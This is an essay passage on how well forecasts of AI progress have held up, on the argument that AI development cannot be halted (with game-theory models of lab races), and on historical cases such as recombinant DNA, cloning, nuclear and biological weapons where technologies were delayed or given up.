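In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast dates, and the biggest influence was METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, about five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Among the model runs that matched METR's figure, half produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.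 They now put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

The February date is less reliable than the others. A result that was very unlikely under the model suggests that something in the model is wrong, and selecting the few runs that match the result doesn't fix the problem. The authors said they had looked for the cause without reaching strong conclusions.

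That month Sentinel, a separate forecasting group, also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). The two groups' revisions are only partly independent, since both were reacting to the same month's news.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR's estimate was well above that.

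### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The people in these examples follow AI full-time. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a wider group, including superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments on many subjects.

In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked superforecasters and AI experts to predict how models would score on several tests by the middle of the decade, and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that by 2025 at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%. Both groups underestimated progress, though the experts came closer. Across the AI questions the institute later checked, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about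 25%.

The institute also found that biosecurity specialists underestimated what models could already do. The typical specialist expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but a model already matched such a team when researchers ran the test in 2025.

In late 2025 the institute started a standing panel of AI experts. The typical member gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026. This fits the earlier misses, though one early success doesn't prove that 20% was a bad estimate.

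Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast benchmark scores and AI company revenue for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the benchmark forecasts were fairly good, but that revenue was much higher than the typical participant expected.

### Benchmarks and paid work

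Sceptics accept that the scores are rising but question what they mean. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR's tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, added that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample, and that its tasks don't punish mistakes or involve working with anyone else. METR agrees with much of this. It compares the people it timed to new hires who know little about the project, and it found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

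METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone on the company's own research completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Models with a horizon of a work week on METR's tasks had a horizon only a small fraction as long on OpenAI's.

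The same rough calculation, which extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, gives an 80% horizon that hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. This fits Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is growing. The agents got much better at tasks they usually failed but did not become dependable on short ones.

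The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5% of projects, although the leading models already had time horizons of hours on METR's tasks. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The 2025 score supported the sceptics' claim that benchmarks overstate practical ability, but the later scores show that practical ability can also rise very quickly, at least on projects that a client can hand over with a written brief.

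### Which forecasts held

Forecasters have done best with quantities that grow because companies spend money on them. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation AI would need to transform the economy, and used that to forecast when it would happen. In a review quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander wrote that she was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. She had relied mainly on a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

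Particular events are harder to forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. The results are similarly mixed, with three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four open or too early to grade. The wrong one was about competitors, as Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fall behind.

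Forecasts of social effects have often been too early even when the technology improved as expected. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read scans better than radiologists could. Software became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still can't find enough radiologists.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Since about 2020, broad panels have mostly underestimated AI's test results and its makers' revenue. The pioneers of the 1960s expected human-level machines decades too soon, and people who forecast AI's effects on jobs often make the same kind of mistake. Specialists who follow the data closely have made both kinds of error within two years.

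The record gives some support to forecasts of measured AI ability about a year ahead, though even these can be wrong by a factor of two or more. It gives much less support to any particular date for superhuman AI. Kokotajlo's dates moved by about two years between February and November 2026, and he now expects superhuman AI in less time than that.

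## The argument that development cannot be halted

Forecasters disagree about when superhuman AI will arrive, but some people think the date matters little because nobody can prevent it. They hold the inevitability thesis, the claim that people will build any technology they can, whatever anyone decides. If they are right, trying to halt AI is a waste of effort, and governments should prepare for it instead.

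### Vinge's argument

Vinge put the thesis in one line of his 1993 essay: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." The word "can" leaves room for technical failure. He thought it possible that brains do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case computers might never catch up. But he thought that if people could build superhuman machines, they would. Even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the result, he wrote, work towards it would continue.

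His argument has three premises, the last of which he left unstated:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. If one country bans an advance, another will get it first.
3. No ban can cover everyone.

Vinge mentioned science-fiction laws against building "a machine in the likeness of the human mind", an idea best known from Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He thought real laws of this kind would only affect who got the machine. Similarly, he argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competition would favour machines without such rules.

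This argument mixes two different claims. The first is that somebody will eventually build superhuman machines, and the second is that they will arrive soon and laws can't change the date by much.

### Eventually, or soon

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the first claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even a neglected line of research would become easier as instruments and general knowledge improved, until a tiny effort was enough.

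Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop, or people might continue research forever without developing it. The conjecture does not include dates for when technologies will be developed. He accepted that funding decisions can affect which capabilities are developed first, and that people may obtain a capability without using it.

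Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded the startup Mechanize with the aim of automating the whole economy, go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that we will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose. They compare humanity to a stream that people can obstruct but not keep from reaching the bottom of a valley.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had been separate from his own for more than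 10,000 years yet had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

The pairs of inventors are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up, aluminium would still have become cheap. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so the example doesn't show what happens when people do try. The Aztecs are better evidence that technologies arrive eventually than that they arrive soon. They had no iron tools, though people in the Old World had been smelting iron for well over two thousand years. Kremer found even larger gaps between regions that rising seas had cut off from one another. Separate societies may converge in the long run, but one can be thousands of years behind another.

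Barnett and colleagues discuss some apparent counterexamples. They argue that the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison for AI, because nothing else does what they do, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They conclude that people can't forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, although delaying it "may be possible".

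A ban that eventually fails can still delay a technology for a long time. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 5% chance of collapsing in any given year. It has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, an 8% chance of lasting fifty and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. The ban will almost certainly fail eventually, but on average it lasts twenty years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

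She also doubts that the economic pull of a valuable technology is as strong as the thesis requires. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. People have held back other technologies on purpose, including human cloning and geoengineering.

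Barnett and colleagues think delay would be a mistake anyway, because full automation could bring medical cures and great wealth sooner. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting software engineers to help hasten it. But if recruiting engineers would hasten automation, engineers could delay it by refusing to join. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, summed up the Mechanize position as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and urged people to reject it.

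### When competition forces a choice

The inevitability thesis is one form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most historians and sociologists who study single inventions closely reject that view because they see people making choices. The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two sides in a 2015 paper. He discussed the argument again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, when he was working on AI governance at Google DeepMind.

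Dafoe argues that both sides can be right at different scales. Within one community, over a few years, people choose which technologies to use. Over longer periods, communities compete for money and territory, and one that adopts a more powerful technology puts pressure on the others to adopt it or lose ground. Historians of technology often say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

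Dafoe's main example is Japan. After about 1600 the ruling Tokugawa shoguns gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the result when he says the Japanese lost the technology, because gunsmiths went on making old-fashioned matchlocks. But the country did fall about two centuries behind in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Within fifteen years the old regime had collapsed, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan had so long to choose only because it was an island. A country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner.

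Perry could force Japan to change because the United States already had steamships, they gave it a decisive advantage, and they could reach Japan. If any of these conditions had been missing, Japan could have carried on as before. So Dafoe's mechanism explains why one country can't abstain for long while its rivals go ahead. It doesn't show that countries would fail if they all abstained together, since no rival would then have the advantage that Perry had. Dafoe also thinks that military competition has weakened in modern times and that countries now share more of a common culture, though the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

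He gave another reason to think that breakthroughs come roughly on schedule. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before they were useful, because computation was too expensive. Once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody soon finds what works. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If this is right, the timing of breakthroughs depends largely on the supply of computing power. People could change that supply, because it depends on decisions by chip companies and governments.

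### A race between two labs

Vinge's first two premises describe a familiar situation in game theory. Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would have preferred to slow and get 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow don't help, because each lab does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

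Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI industry as a prisoner's dilemma after more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a petition saying that no lab could slow down alone. The signatories accepted Vinge's claim about competition but drew the opposite conclusion, that governments should back an international framework to slow all the labs together.

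Suppose instead that a lab racing alone gets only 2.5, because its dangerous system threatens both labs, and that the other payoffs stay the same. If B slows, A now does better to slow as well, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B races, A still does better to race. Both labs slowing and both labs racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on trust. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will slow. Slowing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average. Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Slowing is the better choice when p is above two-thirds.

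In this version of the game, believing the inevitability thesis helps to make it true. A lab leader who is sure that nobody will slow down puts p near zero, which makes racing the best reply. Some critics of determinism similarly complain that talk of inevitability leaves citizens unable to imagine anything else. Dafoe answers that a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help people either, and that they should focus their efforts where the system won't resist them.

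Whether the labs are in the first game or the second depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Grace made up an example to show this. Two players have ten units of wealth each, and building a weapon costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is also a chance, d, that everything is destroyed and both players lose their ten units. She worked out the case where d is 50%, in which each player should copy the other. Solving it for any value of d gives three ranges:

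| Chance of destruction | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other player does |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other player does |

In reality, people would lose far more in a catastrophe than they could gain by winning a race. If destruction means losing 1,000 units instead of ten, the lower limit falls from 45% to just under 1%, while the upper one stays at 90%. Between those limits, a player wants to hold back if the other will. Grace reported that the typical machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. At 5%, a player should hold back if there is at least a 17% chance that the other will do the same.

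These payoffs are invented, and a lab that puts the danger well below 1% would still want to race. The example also leaves out the players' disagreement about the odds. But it shows that a rival's existence isn't enough to make racing the best choice. Grace wrote elsewhere, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), that an AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner could be the AI itself.

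Slowing down can be the better choice even when a rival refuses to. In one of Grace's models, the rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and half of each lab's safety work also benefits the other. By her figures, the careful lab should put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because it does more good by making the rival's system somewhat safer than by trying to beat it. She does not claim that the model is accurate, only that such questions are harder than discussions of AI races usually suggest.

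Grace also pointed out an odd implication of the argument that the United States can't slow down because China won't. If that is the only obstacle, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, since it could propose that both countries slow down and the United States would accept.

### How racing reduces safety

Labs that race also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, formalising Vinge's remark that competition favours machines without safety rules.

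In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

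When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. When μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the only stable outcome is for none of them to take any precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases. In the simplest, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and every team chooses the same safety level:

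s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

So more teams and more enmity both mean less safety. In the other two cases, each team knows either its own capability or everybody's. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from their formulas:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
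| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more makes things worse. Two teams that know nothing each have an even chance of winning. If one of them cuts its precautions slightly, it gains a little on its rival, but its victory would also be more dangerous, and when μ is 2 the cut isn't worth making.

A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning with full precautions, so it cuts them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, because if it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

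There are exceptions. When skill counts for little and the teams don't much mind losing, it is safer for all capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. But it is always safest if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. AI companies are far from that, since they publish test scores for each new model and outside groups such as Epoch AI compare them.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them and favouring lines of research in which taking risks gains little. They acknowledged that secrecy has a drawback, because teams that hide their progress find it harder to trust one another and reach an agreement. In the two-lab game, this difficulty would lower p.

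The model makes the strong assumptions that there is a single race with a single winner, that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that no government can step in. It shows how bad an unregulated race could get, but it can't show that the race is unstoppable, because stopping isn't one of the options.

### How many people a ban must reach

Vinge's unstated premise, that no ban can cover everyone, was at the centre of an argument in 2000. That year Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread without limit. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit. He also thought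 that knowledge alone might one day be enough for someone to cause mass destruction. Dixon reported at the time in *Manifest Technology* that Joy raised the possibility that scientists should voluntarily give up research in these fields, which Joy called "relinquishment".

Joy took the history of the atomic bomb as a warning that momentum, as well as competition, can drive development. Physicists had joined the project because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of them thought the work should stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for going on. Joy suspected that they continued mainly because the first test was so close. If so, a weapons project can continue after the threat that prompted it has ended. Joy also pointed to an early attempt at relinquishment, the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. The plan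 grew out of a proposal that countries hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable, and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the right response. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". But he supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous projects, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, while continuing the rest of the field.

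Others attacked the idea of a ban directly. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, observed that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group in a world of six billion people, and he thought enforcing a ban by coercion would be a nightmare. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that people can't even agree whether cars have been good for society, so they could hardly judge in advance which technologies to give up. His objection is strong against giving up whole fields but weaker against Kurzweil's narrower version, because people can agree not to release a self-copying machine without first settling whether nanotechnology as a whole is good.

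Joy expected the key breakthrough towards self-copying nanomachines within about twenty years. Twenty-six years later nobody has built one, although no government banned the research. So a technology that people call inevitable may still be far off.

More's objection was a good one against banning technologies that a small laboratory might develop. Frontier AI is different at present, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the leading models. Most of these companies depend on chips designed by Nvidia. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Grace included limits on the production and trade of chips in her list of ways to slow AI down. A ban on training new frontier models would have to bind dozens of organisations rather than billions of people.

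That number would grow over time. According to Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, algorithms improved by about 200% a year, so the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only about 400 in five years, and thousands of organisations could afford those. But the leading labs produce many of these improvements, so a halt that covered their research as well as their training runs would slow the decline.

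## Technologies that were delayed, limited or given up

The inevitability thesis implies that people never deliberately leave a feasible and valuable technology alone for long. There are quite a few possible counterexamples, but some are weaker than they look, and at least one ban was secretly broken.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into that of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium found in both laboratories and the human gut. Berg stopped the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

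Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 they had made *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. The following July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Two of the eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had led the 1973 work.

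Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work under rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that precautions should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as people learned more. The safest experiments required only a lab coat and a ban on eating at the bench, while the most dangerous permitted experiments required airlocks and showers. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

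The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976. Congress never made them law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene broke the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results. Within a few years researchers concluded that the dangers were minimal.

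The pause shows that scientists can stop, and they lost little by it. But it was much more limited than giving up a technology, because it covered a narrow set of experiments for less than a year, and they knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it.

### Human clones and edited babies

Human cloning is a better test because the restraint has lasted almost thirty years. After Scottish scientists presented Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, people immediately began to talk about cloning humans, and governments rushed to ban it, according to STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020). By 2017 more than 40 countries had formal bans, but the United States and China did not (Masci, 2017).

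Since then scientists have cloned human embryos and monkeys, but there is no good evidence of a cloned human baby. The one well-known claim, a girl called Eve, came without proof, and Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* reports that most people think it was a hoax. Bans can't be the whole explanation, since some countries have none. Refractor's *30 years since Dolly the sheep* gives safety as the main barrier, because animal cloning still fails often. There is also little to gain from cloning a person, since people have other ways to have a baby.

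Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, whose DNA he had altered to protect them from HIV. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). The court found that three edited babies had been born, and it also convicted two of his colleagues.

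He Jiankui's breach of the norm against creating gene-edited babies did not set off a race to make more. Most scientists still oppose the practice, and in 2025 three gene-therapy organizations called for a 10-year worldwide moratorium on its clinical use (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their members mostly treat patients who are already born, so a moratorium would restrict little of their work.

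But pressure to lift the restrictions is growing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. One founder estimated the cost at as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapy after birth often costs millions. In the United States, Congress forbids the drug regulator to consider such experiments. The head of Origin Genomics hopes to change that, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), and the bioethicist Alta Charo fears that people will travel to countries with looser rules.

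NPR also reported on Nicole Ezra, who has an inherited condition that makes colorectal cancer likely. She and her husband used IVF to look for an embryo without the mutation and found one, but lost the pregnancy. Embryo screening can substitute for editing, but it doesn't work for every couple. As editing becomes more accurate, families like theirs lose more by waiting.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues, who think automation is inevitable, regard nuclear weapons as the fairest comparison for AI. President John F. Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine today in its annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation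 risks* (2026).

Kennedy said this would happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over whether to allow seven inspections or three. That August they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

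The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart. Several other countries, including South Korea and Taiwan, gave up programmes under American pressure while relying on American protection. Giving up nuclear weapons may have left some countries much less safe. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. But Ukraine had never had the codes to launch the warheads.

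India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, North Korea signed and then left, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and SIPRI reports that most of them deployed new systems in 2025. Restraint has kept the number of nuclear-armed states well below what Kennedy feared, but it has not got rid of the technology.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

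The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Americans gave up little, since their nuclear weapons could already deter an attack. The convention had no inspection system.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty and then expanded its own programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violations in 1992.

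A government can break the rules on biological weapons for years with little risk of being caught, because a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Enriching uranium for bombs is easier to detect because it takes a large plant and unusual equipment.

### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

In March 1971 Congress narrowly voted to stop paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, on which the government had already spent about a billion dollars. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, a ban that President Trump ordered regulators to lift in 2025.

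Other countries went ahead with supersonic airliners after the United States cancelled its own. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. The United States lost jobs at Boeing and some prestige, and its airlines kept flying slower, cheaper planes. But Concorde's makers never recovered its development costs, and only two airlines ever flew it regularly, so Congress may simply have cancelled a bad investment.

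Countries that gave up nuclear power probably lost much more. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied several of them. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the start of American resistance to 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, to shut its reactors. AI Impacts estimates the losses at billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.

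AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also describes how restraint can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, every doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction. Then rules and protests made plants more expensive, so companies built fewer and learned less about building them cheaply. AI Impacts says that American safety rules raised construction costs tenfold. This may overstate the rules' effect, since high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry. But France, under different rules, kept building, and neighbours that favoured restraint had no way to stop it.

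### Were these technologies really tempting?

One objection is that people rarely give up anything they badly want. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group has investigated nuclear power and two other cases that seem to qualify.

One such technology is geoengineering, in particular cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments, and critics then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to proceed. A norm that rests on the opinion of a small community can change very quickly. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on studying the idea in 2006,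 the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Another example is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts attributes regulators' caution partly to incentives, since they are blamed for approving a harmful trial but seldom for blocking a useful one.

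AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its cases is that it isn't clear who could have kept the gains. Earlier vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps little extra to Pfizer. A country that cooled the planet would pay for a benefit everyone shared. But some gains would have gone to the country that acted, since the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by switching from coal to nuclear power.

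Maas covers a wider range of technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, and a design by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In a later note, Maas put his list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed a lot of checking. He includes unintended delays, such as that of the flying shuttle, a simple weaving aid that appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. He also suggests that early electric cars lost out because petrol cars seemed more masculine, although short range and slow charging would explain it just as well. Teller's bomb was easy for the United States to give up because its smaller bombs could already destroy any city.

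It is hard to say how representative such lists are. Maas argues that they miss many successes, because hardly anyone remembers the weapons that states dropped. They also miss secret failures. A historian listing successful bans in 1985 might well have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating. He Jiankui announced his own breach of the norm against creating gene-edited babies, and someone more discreet might not have been caught.

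### Five features

The seven main cases differ in ways that help to explain how well restraint worked.

| | Advantage given up | Can others see cheating? | Few suppliers? | Substitute? | Disaster first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
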